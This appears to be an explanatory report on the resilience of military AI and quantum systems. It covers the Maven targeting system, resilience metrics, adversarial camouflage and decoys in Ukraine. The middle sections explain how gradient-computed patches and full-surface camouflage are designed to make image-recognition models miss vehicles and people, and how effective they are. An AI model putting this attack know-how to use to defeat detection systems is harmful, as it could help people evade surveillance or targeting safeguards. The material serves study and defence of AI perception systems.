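# Resilience of Military AI and Quantum Systems: Deception, Fragility, Cyberattack and Low-Technology Fallbacks

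## What military AI and quantum systems do, and what resilience means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work soldiers and analysts used to do themselves, such as spotting vehicles in drone video, sorting intelligence reports or steering a drone. Military quantum technology is hardware that uses the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light, so far mostly to measure time, motion and magnetic fields very precisely. Armed forces already use AI daily in war, but apart from the older atomic clocks, most quantum hardware is still being tested. Both can fail, and an enemy has good reason to make them fail. A force that relies on them therefore needs resilience, the ability to keep doing the essential part of a mission during a failure or attack and to recover afterwards.

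### Three uses of AI

Image recognition does the first sorting. A model learns from many labelled pictures what a tank or a radar looks like, then marks similar shapes in new pictures. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones collected more video than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Maven's models now draw a yellow box around each suspected target on the user's screen, and a person checks the label.

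A decision-support system gathers and ranks information or options for a commander. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS. The system shows their data on one map. For a given target, it proposes aircraft or other weapons, compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and lets the user order the strike from the same screen.

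Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Accounts differ on how directly the model contributes to target lists. A source told CBS News that it is mainly used to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still direct the targeting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using it to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. Both accounts may be accurate if different users use the model differently.

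Autonomous vehicles are drones, boats and ground vehicles that software steers for some or all of a journey. A drone that can steer itself does not need a radio link, which an enemy could jam. Tech Brew reports that AI has powered drone navigation in the war in Ukraine.

### Four quantum technologies

Quantum devices rely on two effects, superposition and entanglement. An object in superposition is in a combination of two or more states at once. When two objects are entangled, the result of measuring one limits the possible results of measuring the other, however far apart they are. Engineers have built four kinds of device that use these effects, and they are at very different stages of development.

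Quantum sensors measure quantities such as magnetic fields and acceleration by reading how they change the state of atoms. Their main military attraction is navigation without satellites. A sensor can improve inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up measured accelerations and rotations from a known start, or it can match the local magnetic field against a map. The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, judged sensing the most mature military use of quantum technology and "poised for mission use", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Giordano (2026), in *Quantum Technologies*, is more guarded because size, weight, power supply and calibration still limit what a vehicle can carry. Companies were still test-flying such equipment in September 2026, for example on a small drone (Szondy 2026, *Quantum compass takes flight on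 Northrop's Lumberjack drone*).

Atomic clocks keep time using the stable frequency at which atoms absorb radiation. Satellite navigation depends on them because a receiver works out its position from the travel time of radio signals. A timing error of one billionth of a second throws off the measured distance by about 30 centimetres. GPS satellites have carried atomic clocks for decades. Optical clocks, a newer and more precise type, are only beginning to leave the laboratory.

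Quantum communication today mostly means quantum key distribution, which sends an encryption key as a series of faint light signals. Intercepting the signals disturbs them, which the sender and receiver can detect. But long links need relay stations, where an intruder can read the key. China completed a network of about 1,250 miles between Beijing and Shanghai in 2016. The Defense Science Board nevertheless concluded that the technique lacked the capability and security for US military missions, and Giordano calls it a niche tool.

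Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. They may one day simulate new materials or break much of today's encryption, but in 2026 they are still research machines. The Pentagon's July 2025 assessment put useful ones at least ten years away, and Giordano reports an internal consensus of 10 to 15 years.

Militaries depend more on AI than on quantum systems. In 2026, a quantum sensor failure mostly disrupts a trial, while a failure of decision-support software can delay wartime operations.

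### How heavily the United States used Maven in Iran

The US-Israeli air campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day's pace was roughly three times the later pace. Accounts differ on whether the 13,000 were "strikes" or "targets", which may not be the same thing.

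It is harder to say how much of this speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, compare it with the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and find that the pace more than doubled. The Washington Post, quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), credited AI only "in part". Aircraft, munitions and months of planning also helped determine the pace, and none of the totals separates the strikes that needed Maven from those that were only processed through it.

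Staffing is better evidence of dependence. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the software stops, those 20 people cannot do the work of 2,000, and they cannot count on the older tools either. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and every US combatant command now uses it.

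The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use grew by 89% from one month to the next during the air campaign, and that the language models processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) in one day. It also reports that Stanley told an AI conference his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but whether the supply of computing power could keep up.

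### Deception, fragility and cyberattack

Systems like these fail for three reasons. One is deception, in which the system works as designed but the enemy feeds it false information. The simplest case is an inflatable tank that a recognition model identifies as real. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) warns that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting an opponent's data a military strategy in its own right. Outdated data can mislead a system in much the same way without an enemy's involvement, and investigators suspect this happened in the US strike on a school in Minab.

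Fragility means that the system breaks or degrades without anyone attacking it. The Congressional Research Service notes that tiny movements or changes in temperature can disrupt a quantum state in quantum hardware. Physicists call the loss of a quantum state through contact with its surroundings decoherence. AI can also fail without being attacked. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, depending on the model, though newer models may well do better.

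In a cyberattack, someone alters or disables the system. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory simulated on a light military vehicle. They imitated malware in the small computer that controls the engine's cooling fan, which kept the fan from switching off. The fan draws about 50 horsepower and takes away roughly a quarter of the torque available to the wheels. The vehicle kept driving, but its fuel efficiency fell by about 11% over the affected stretch. A defensive program then detected the abnormal engine temperature and reinstalled the controller's software.

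The categories sometimes overlap. For example, a spy who breaks into a database to plant false records is using a cyberattack to deceive. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. A spare part can replace a fragile component that fails, but a decoy that fools the original will also fool the spare, and a second copy of hacked software has the same vulnerability as the first.

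### Robustness, resilience and a number for the second

Robustness is the ability to keep performing normally despite disturbance, without needing to recover. A radio unaffected by jamming is robust. If jamming silences the radio for a minute and the crew then carries on by field telephone, the unit is resilient. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, call it generally naive to expect a system robust enough to lose no performance under attack. They look instead for slow degradation and fast recovery. The US standards institute NIST likewise defines resilience as keeping essential capabilities going, even in a degraded state, and recovering "in a time frame consistent with mission needs".

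Engineers put a number on this by plotting performance against time. Michel Bruneau and colleagues measured the area lost during a disruption, and Ouyang and Dueñas-Osorio turned it into a ratio between zero and one in 2012, a history that *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) recounts. The ratio is

R = (area under the performance curve) / (full performance × time).

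For example, a targeting cell's main system might be down for ten hours in a 24-hour period. The staff manage 20% of their normal work during the outage and all of it in the other 14 hours. The area is 14 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 16 hours of full performance, so R is 16/24, or about 67%. If the staff had a fallback, a simpler way of doing the task, that kept them at 60% during the outage, the area would rise to 14 + 6 = 20 and R to about 83%.

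Faster repair can produce the same improvement. If the cell has no fallback but technicians restore the system in five hours, the area is again 19 + 1 = 20.

| Case | Hours of full performance lost | R over the 24 hours | R over the outage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours at 20% | 8 | 67% | 20% |
| Ten hours at 60%, with a fallback | 4 | 83% | 60% |
| Five hours at 20%, with faster repair | 4 | 83% | 20% |

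The last column is there because researchers do not agree on the time window. Ellis and colleagues divide by the whole length of the mission. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) counts only the time from the start of the disruption to full recovery. For a flat outage like this one, that window gives a five-hour failure the same R as a ten-hour one, so it helps that the paper also reports depth and duration separately. A fixed window avoids that problem, but a longer one raises R. Because the same ten-hour outage gives an R of about 95% over a week, any quoted R should be reported with its window.

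A more serious problem is that the measure weights every hour equally. Suppose four of the 24 hours decide the battle, and a commander counts each of them as worth five ordinary ones. If the ten-hour outage misses all four, the weighted R is 80%. If it covers all four, R drops to 48%, even though the fault and the repair time are the same. An attacker who can choose when to strike will aim for those four hours. With the 60% fallback, R in that case is 74%. The factor of five is invented, and a real commander would have to guess both the weight and which hours will be decisive.

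The curve also depends on what counts as performance. Ligo and colleagues describe a military simulation in which an attack halved a system's technical performance with no significant effect on the mission. A system can also perform well technically without the mission succeeding. Maven does very well when measured by targets struck per day, but in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes the former US official Steven Feldstein saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

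Ligo and colleagues point out that a stronger attack lowers the R of an unchanged system, so two systems with the same R may have faced very different attacks. They suggest plotting performance against the attacker's effort instead of time, though an enemy's effort is hard to observe. Each curve also records only one event, and *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that only a set of curves from different disruptions can show a system's general capacity to cope. A cell that scores 83% after a power cut might score far worse after a cyberattack that also reaches its backup.

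Deception is hard to measure this way because the curve may never dip. A recognition model that marks inflatable tanks as targets for ten hours still produces its usual number of targets, so anyone who measures only output will record an R of 100%.

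## Patterns designed to fool image recognition

An adversarial pattern is a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image-recognition model err, usually by missing the object that carries it. When the model misses an object, there is no detection on the screen for anyone to check. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which works on the human eye, an adversarial pattern works on the model, so a person may easily see a garish truck that the software fails to mark.

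Researchers published thousands of papers on such attacks between 2013 and 2020, mostly testing them on computers. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, argued that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than those papers imply. Experiments from 2026 support that view for cameras high overhead, but much less for cameras a few metres away.

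### Why a trained model can be pushed into error

A recognition model turns the numbers in an image into scores, such as one for "truck". During training, software uses a formula called the loss to measure how wrong the scores are. It then calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, changed slightly. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

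An attacker can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the image instead. The gradient then shows whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Tiny changes in the right directions add up. A very simple model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and sum the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and the attacker shifts each value by 0.01, each shift moves the score by only 0.0005, but together they move it by about 1.5. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, moving the score by about 0.03. Real models are far more complicated, but close to any one image they behave enough like this for the attack to work.

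Such a small perturbation changes every pixel, so the attacker needs access to the digital image. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone with that access has already broken into the network and could do worse things there. To fool a camera from outside, the attacker has to change the scene. Tom Brown and colleagues showed in 2017 that a colourful sticker was enough. The sticker is a localised patch, which changes a small area strongly and the rest of the image not at all. A flat patch stops working when the camera moves round to the other side. Full-surface camouflage avoids this by covering a whole vehicle or outfit, so that part of the pattern faces the camera from any direction.

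### What the attacker optimises

A useful pattern has to work in many pictures that nobody has taken yet. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, give the usual way of stating this goal. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the pattern T that minimises

E [ D( I(T, c) ) ], averaged over conditions c drawn from C.

Here c is one set of viewing conditions (the camera's angle, direction and distance, and the lighting), and C is the range of conditions the attacker expects. I(T, c) is the resulting picture, which software produces by wrapping the pattern around a three-dimensional model and adding a background. D is the detector's confidence that the object is there, and E is the average.

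A pattern can fail in the field if the conditions simulated during its design leave out mud, fog or a steep camera angle. It can also fail if the simulated picture differs from a photograph of real paint. The attacker rarely has the enemy's detector and usually designs the pattern against a substitute, so it may not fool the real one.

Averaging over viewing angles can also hide a pattern's failures. If a pattern cuts the detector's confidence to 5% from nine angles but leaves it at 90% from a tenth, the average is 13.5%, which looks like a success. A drone that circles the vehicle will still reach the tenth angle. Lou and colleagues therefore search for the conditions in which the pattern works worst while they compute it. In physical tests, their full method lowered a standard detection score by about 6% more than the best competing pattern.

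Patterns also become less effective when they have to work in many situations. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation, using a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. A decal computed for a single picture, with a free choice of colours, made the model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A decal designed for many vehicles, heights and positions made it lose only 6.5%, and 3% when the colours had to be printable. Fooling a model in one image is therefore weak evidence that a pattern would work on a moving vehicle.

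### A small classifier and a real Jeep

The RAND team first tested how much an attacker needs to know about a network to fool it. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. It labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then altered every pixel slightly, simulating attackers with five different levels of knowledge about the network.

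| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker without access to the target network's weights trained a substitute network and designed the attack against that. Most of the resulting errors carried over to the target. Even this attacker lowered the target's accuracy most of the way to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

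Military models may not be this easy to attack. The team deliberately used a simple network, and public models did much better on the same pictures. The team also suspected that the substitute resembled the real network unusually closely because the pictures in this collection are so alike. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%.

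In the second experiment, the team attached printed patterns to a Jeep Wrangler and drove it around a high-desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The attacker was given complete knowledge of the three detection models. When the team added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero, but the effect was weaker on the real Jeep. In examples from about 100 feet (30 metres), the models marked the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them.

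Two of the three models were not designed for desert conditions, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a pattern. But these flaws do not affect the loss of detail with height, which is due to optics. With the simulated camera that Shrestha and colleagues used, one pixel covers about 5.6 centimetres of ground from a height of 40 metres. A two-metre decal is 36 pixels across from that height and 18 from 80 metres, and any detail smaller than a pixel blurs into an average colour.

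Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from surveillance aircraft at around 25,000 feet would take patterns at least the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that hardly move. A small drone at 80 feet, however, is within the range where their patterns still had some effect.

### Does one failed frame expose the vehicle?

The RAND study also argues that even a nearly perfect pattern would not hide a moving vehicle from video. A pattern that works in 99% of frames fails in one out of 100. At 30 frames a second, the vehicle would be detected about every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it, according to the study.

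According to a note in the study, this assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a failure in one frame makes a failure in the next no more likely. Real video doesn't meet this assumption, because consecutive frames show the same vehicle from almost the same angle, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. Shrestha and colleagues saw this kind of clustering in their photographs of model vehicles. Their decal barely changed the detector's confidence from six of seven camera positions, but lowered it by 0.15 on average from the seventh.

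Correlation changes the spacing of detections but not their average rate of one per 100 frames. If each success or failure lasts three seconds, or 90 frames, the detector misses the vehicle for about five minutes on average, then detects it in 90 consecutive frames. The table shows the chance that a drone detects the vehicle at least once in a 30-second pass.

| Pattern's success rate | Every frame independent | Result lasts 3 seconds | Result lasts the whole pass |
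|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | 10% | 1% |
| 70% | almost 100% | 97% | 30% |

RAND's argument therefore fails for the 99% pattern it describes. It is stronger at 70%, which is closer to the result of a 2026 experiment with a camouflaged model car. A pattern that weak would probably fail to hide the vehicle throughout a pass, unless the drone kept watching from an angle where the pattern worked well. The three-second figure is invented, and a real estimate would need video of a camouflaged vehicle from a moving drone.

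### A printed decal tested against an ordinary one

Shrestha and colleagues studied how much of an attack's effect remains when a real printer has to produce it. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46% less vivid than specified. They then computed pairs of two-metre decals for vehicle roofs. One decal in each pair could use only the colours measured from the chart, while the other could use an idealised range. Otherwise, all seventeen recorded settings were the same. The team placed the decals on three vehicles in a simulated city, none of which had been used to design the decals, and tested eleven recognition models on 2,534 views from heights of 19 to 63 metres.

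The study's most useful feature is its control. Any large object stuck to a roof can confuse a model, whatever is printed on it. The team therefore also tested an ordinary cargo marking of the same size on the same vehicles, and subtracted:

net success = success rate of the computed decal − success rate of the ordinary marking.

The printable colours did not always weaken the attack. On DeepLabv3-R101, a segmentation model (one that labels each pixel instead of drawing a box), the printable decal succeeded more often than the idealised one by 0.120, or 12 percentage points. Compared with the ordinary marking, the two decals had net success of +0.494 and +0.596. But the model found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal. The attack was less effective against two segmentation models that found 85–88% of the vehicles without one, with net success of about +0.18 on one model and under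 +0.02 on the other.

Detectors, which draw boxes around objects, were even harder to fool. Net success did not exceed +0.026 on any of the four, including the one whose gradients the team had used to compute the decals. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from simply having an object on the roof. This effect may account for most of the success reported in any study of detectors that doesn't control for it.

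Height mattered, as it did with the Jeep. Against another segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, the printable decal succeeded in 69% of views from almost directly above at 19–30 metres, but in under 4% at 50–63 metres. It never succeeded from more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

For the physical test, the team stuck printed decals on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed each with and without its decal, at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. In 21 usable pairs the detector found the vehicle without the decal every time, and it also found it every time with the decal. No successes in 21 attempts still leaves room for a true rate of up to

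1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

at 95% confidence. The rate in simulation was 0.121, so the test could not rule it out. If the true rate were 0.121, a run of 21 failures would still happen about 7% of the time.

Even that limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always gave the same result, there would be only seven independent trials and the limit would rise to about 0.35. The researchers estimate that it would take around 100 pairs to settle the question. They could not physically test the attack on segmentation models, where it had worked best, because their segmentation model outlined the toy vehicles well enough in only 5 of 24 photographs without decals.

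### Camouflage that worked on real objects

Several 2026 papers report much better results from patterns that cover the whole target. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a vehicle camouflage against four detectors at once and also tested it on others. In simulation, at 5 to 40 metres, it pushed the detector's confidence below 50% in 77–82% of cases, depending on the group of detectors. When they printed it on film and wrapped a 1:18 scale model car in it, success fell by only about ten points, to 66–73%. The paper doesn't give the distances in metres for this physical test. Because it compares the wrapped car with a normal one, part of the effect may come from covering a car in any bold pattern.

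In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, designed a shirt and trousers made up of small camouflage tiles. They chose the tiles' shapes and layout to defeat person detectors. People wearing the printed clothes went undetected more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage, included as a control, had almost no effect.

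In their simulations, the computed pattern's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage's rate rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same range, probably because a figure looks smaller and is harder to detect at a distance. The computed pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore fell from about 79 percentage points to 29.

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a military setting, testing five detectors on drone video of a person in printed clothing. It reports strong results, but only in a chart, and does not state the drone's height. The simulated training used camera angles of only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the pattern is designed for a low, slanting view rather than an overhead one.

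| Study | Surface covered | Physical test | Physical success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Patches on a vehicle | Real Jeep, three models | Partial, up to about 30 m | Up to 120 m high |
| Shrestha and colleagues | One flat panel | Two toy vehicles, one detector | 0 of 21 | Equivalent to 21–49 m high |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole vehicle | 1:18 model, several detector groups | 66–73% | Not given in metres |
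| Wang and colleagues | Shirt and trousers | People indoors and outdoors | Above 90% at most angles | 3–9 m in simulation only |
| Yan and colleagues | Shirt and trousers | Person filmed by drone, five detectors | Chart only | Not given |

These results are more consistent than the success rates suggest. The failures involve small patches seen from above, while the successes involve large patterns, mostly seen from the side and probably from close by. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives some direct evidence that coverage matters. It tested patterns that resemble military splinter camouflage. Placed as a patch on pictures of people, the patterns lowered a detection score by only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with random patterns in the same colours. When they covered all of a simulated person's clothes, they lowered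 it by 0.32 to 0.43. The two tests used different sets of pictures, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. The study was purely digital and explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth.

### What the defences cost

One defence is to analyse each image at several sizes. A pattern computed for one apparent size often fails at another, so Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking every image, running a separate model at each scale and comparing the answers. Training and running several models takes more computing power, which may already be scarce. A less demanding version uses one model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which forces the attacker to make very large patterns.

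The RAND team did not measure how well this works, and attackers can prepare for it. When Yan and colleagues computed their clothing pattern using several apparent sizes, its success rate in simulation rose from 59% to 93%. But those sizes varied only by a factor of 1.5, so a defender could still choose scales outside that range.

A defender who already has a pattern can add pictures of it to the training data and retrain the model to recognise the vehicle underneath. In a RAND simulation with radar reflectors, for example, retraining restored almost all of the lost performance. The difficulty is finding the pattern. In the Maven targeting system, a person checks each yellow box that the model draws, but the model draws no box around a vehicle it misses. Someone has to examine a sample of the images where the software found nothing, which uses some of the time the software was meant to save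 analysts.

The attacker can respond with a new pattern, though changing an old one is not always easy. In the Fraunhofer study, recolouring a finished pattern largely removed its effect. An army that wanted both forest and desert versions would probably have to compute each separately.

Keeping the model and its training data secret may give little protection. In RAND's small experiment, an attacker who knew nothing about either still cut accuracy to 18%, only ten points higher than when the attacker knew everything. The camouflage by Liu and colleagues did slightly better in physical tests against other groups of detectors (73% and 71%) than against the four its designers had used (66%). Those four may simply have been harder to fool, but the camouflage clearly worked on detectors its designers had not used. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers and allies to test the system.

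The RAND team did measure the drawbacks of two other defences. In the first, the defender splits the training data among several models and keeps all but one in reserve in case someone steals the one in use. Each model therefore learns from less data. With three models, accuracy under attack by someone who knew nothing about the model was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. After a theft, switching to a spare would raise accuracy from 8% to 10–12%. The defence therefore lowers accuracy under attack by six to eight percentage points before any theft and raises it by two to four after one.

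The other defence scrambles the pixels of each image in a secret way before the model processes it. This made attacks much less effective, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 20%, from 73% to either 53% (if the study means percentage points) or 58% (if it means a relative drop). Even if scrambling stopped every attack, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than 36% of images on the first reading, or 27% on the second, carried an adversarial pattern, a share that few surveillance systems are likely to encounter.

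Other researchers have built software that looks for the patch and blurs or paints over it. Shrestha and colleagues did not test any of this software, but suspect it would have more trouble finding a printable decal than the patches used to develop it, because the decal contains less fine detail. Comparing the camera's result with another type of sensor's may be a stronger check, since a printed pattern does not affect radar.

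### How far the results carry to the field

These patterns probably matter most at short range. A camera at a guard post, or on a small drone in the last seconds of its approach, sees a person or vehicle at about the distances where full-surface patterns have worked. If the drone steers by a single camera with no operator watching, a few seconds of missed detections could make it lose its target.

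Physical patterns seem to work poorly against surveillance from higher up. The Jeep patterns stopped working above about 30 metres, and the printed decal had almost no effect above 50 metres even in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues cite two other studies that found physical patches weaker than digital ones, but members of the RAND team wrote one of them, so it is not fully independent support. As an exception, they cite a 2022 study by Andrew Du and colleagues, who put patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack still worked against an overhead detector.

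None of the 2026 physical tests described here used a full-size vehicle, and all of them used publicly available models. A military detector trained on its own sensor's images could be easier or harder to fool. The missing experiment would need only a full-size vehicle, a drone flying many separate passes at known heights, and, for comparison, a second vehicle painted in an ordinary pattern of the same size and boldness. Until someone publishes such a test, a force has good reason to assume that an enemy can sometimes use these patterns to hide from a single camera within about ten metres, but little reason to expect them to work from 100 metres up.

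## Decoys, false signals and combining sensors

A decoy is a false target or signal meant to fool people, machines or both. It copies what a sensor would record from the real object, such as the outline of a launcher, the heat of an engine or the strength of a radar echo, whereas an adversarial pattern exploits the errors of a trained model. A good decoy misleads human analysts as well as recognition models, and its builders don't need to know anything about the models. An inflatable tank looks more convincing from farther away because its seams blur, while printed adversarial patterns stop working at a distance.

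### Hiding a target or flooding the defender

Zhang and colleagues, who tested printed patterns on a Jeep in a RAND study, distinguish between hiding a target so that the model misses it and flooding the defender with false targets. Each false target takes up an analyst's time, and ammunition too if the analyst believes it is real. According to the study, enough false alarms may force the defender to ignore the AI system altogether. The defender would then also miss the real targets that the system detects.

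Flooding a defender with decoys has a drawback, because each decoy the defender exposes becomes a labelled example for retraining the model. The RAND team left decoys for future work, so most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where there are no control groups.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukraine with Shaheds, armed long-range drones of Iranian design, and sends cheap lookalikes with them. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes two types of lookalike in use since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and sends them back towards the radar, so a small drone produces an echo close to a Shahed's. Maurin worked in a command post at Pokrovsk during the war and later founded a company that develops decoys.

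In February 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said half of Russia's drones were armed and half were decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). The decoy share was about 40% in the last quarter of 2025 (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*) and about 37% in February 2026 (Kyiv Dialogue, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV*). It varies a lot between raids. In one reported on 2 December 2026, 52 of 77 drones were jet-powered (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*), so at most 25, or 32%, could have been propeller-driven decoys.

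Decoys make air defence look more effective than it is. Anokhin counts 5,131 drones launched in December 2025, including 3,065 strike drones, and 886 hits. Overall, 83% of the drones failed to hit anything. But if every hit came from a strike drone, only 71% of strike drones failed, and nearly half of the drones that defenders could count as stopped were decoys.

It is harder to tell how much the decoys help the armed drones get through. Large raids usually contain a higher share of decoys, yet their hit rates are generally lower. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, more than half of them decoys. The 60 hits amounted to 20% of the strike drones, compared with 29% for the whole month. But large raids also often go deeper into Ukraine, and Anokhin argues that they are mainly meant to exhaust air defences so that more expensive missiles get through, an effect that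 drone hit rates do not measure.

Decoys can also gather information. A Ukrainian expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* said Russia used decoys to locate fire teams, missile batteries and radars. Ukrainian forces later captured a Gerbera decoy with two cameras for spotting interceptors, according to Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025). Shooting at a decoy may therefore reveal a defender's hidden position as well as use up a missile.

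A drone recognised as a decoy is no longer safe to ignore. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike* (Zoria, 2026) describes an enlarged version of the Gerbera decoy drone with a 10-kilogram warhead and a bag of incendiary mixture. Ukrainian military intelligence says this version can fly up to 1,200 kilometres with a warhead of up to 25 kilograms (Mukhina, 2026, *HUR*). Even if a model correctly labels a drone "Gerbera", the crew cannot tell from the label whether it is dangerous.

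Russia has also fitted some Shahed attack drones with mock-ups of an air-to-air missile, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister expected every interceptor unit nearby to go after such an "important" target, which would leave fewer for the rest of the raid.

### What a decoy costs each side

Maurin gives these prices.

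| Item | Price | Compared with a $10,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya decoy | Under $10,000 | – |
| Western surface-to-air missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars | Tens to hundreds of times as much |
| Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | A quarter |

A defender that fires Western missiles at $10,000 decoys spends more than Russia did, even when every shot hits, but it can use up to four Stings on each decoy without exceeding Russia's cost.

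Decoys raise the cost of stopping armed drones whichever weapon the defender uses. If 40% of the drones are decoys and the crew cannot tell them from armed ones, it has to shoot at about 1.7 drones for each armed one. At one shot per drone, this raises the cost of stopping an armed drone from $2,500 to about $4,200 with Stings, and from $1 million to about $1.7 million with million-dollar missiles.

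The decision to fire depends on more than price. A million-dollar missile may be worth using on a drone that is heading for a power station. Using up the missile is often a more serious loss than the money, because the defender may not have another when a ballistic missile arrives. Cheap interceptors protect the missile stock only if there are enough of them. Tyshchenko (2025) reports in *Zelenskyy* that interceptor drones brought down more than 150 targets in a September 2025 raid of 810 drones, nearly half of them decoys. Other defences still had to deal with most of the raid.

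### Dummy launchers, mannequins and a fake radio call

Decoys are also spreading on the ground, partly because hiding has become harder. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal (2026), an advanced enemy can detect a unit's radio emissions, locate their source and direct artillery at it. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, guns and launchers, mostly from China. The more advanced ones imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. Snake Island Institute describes other dummies with solar-powered heaters in their gun barrels, launchers that imitate the smoke of firing, or robotic platforms that move them.

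A decoy's placement can matter as much as its appearance. In December 2026, a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian troops leave a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher in view near a well-hidden real weapon. When the real weapon fires, Ukrainian drone crews search the area and find the dummy first. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* also reports that, in one case, Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a shelter nearby.

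Both sides have used dummy soldiers. Rivero's *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (2024) describes mannequins in a Ukrainian trench early in the war. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (November 2026) reported that Russian forces had placed mannequins along roads to imitate air-defence teams. Analysts at the channel that published the footage thought the mannequins were "likely" meant to fool drones that pick their own targets. Their guess about Russia's intention does not show that any drone was fooled.

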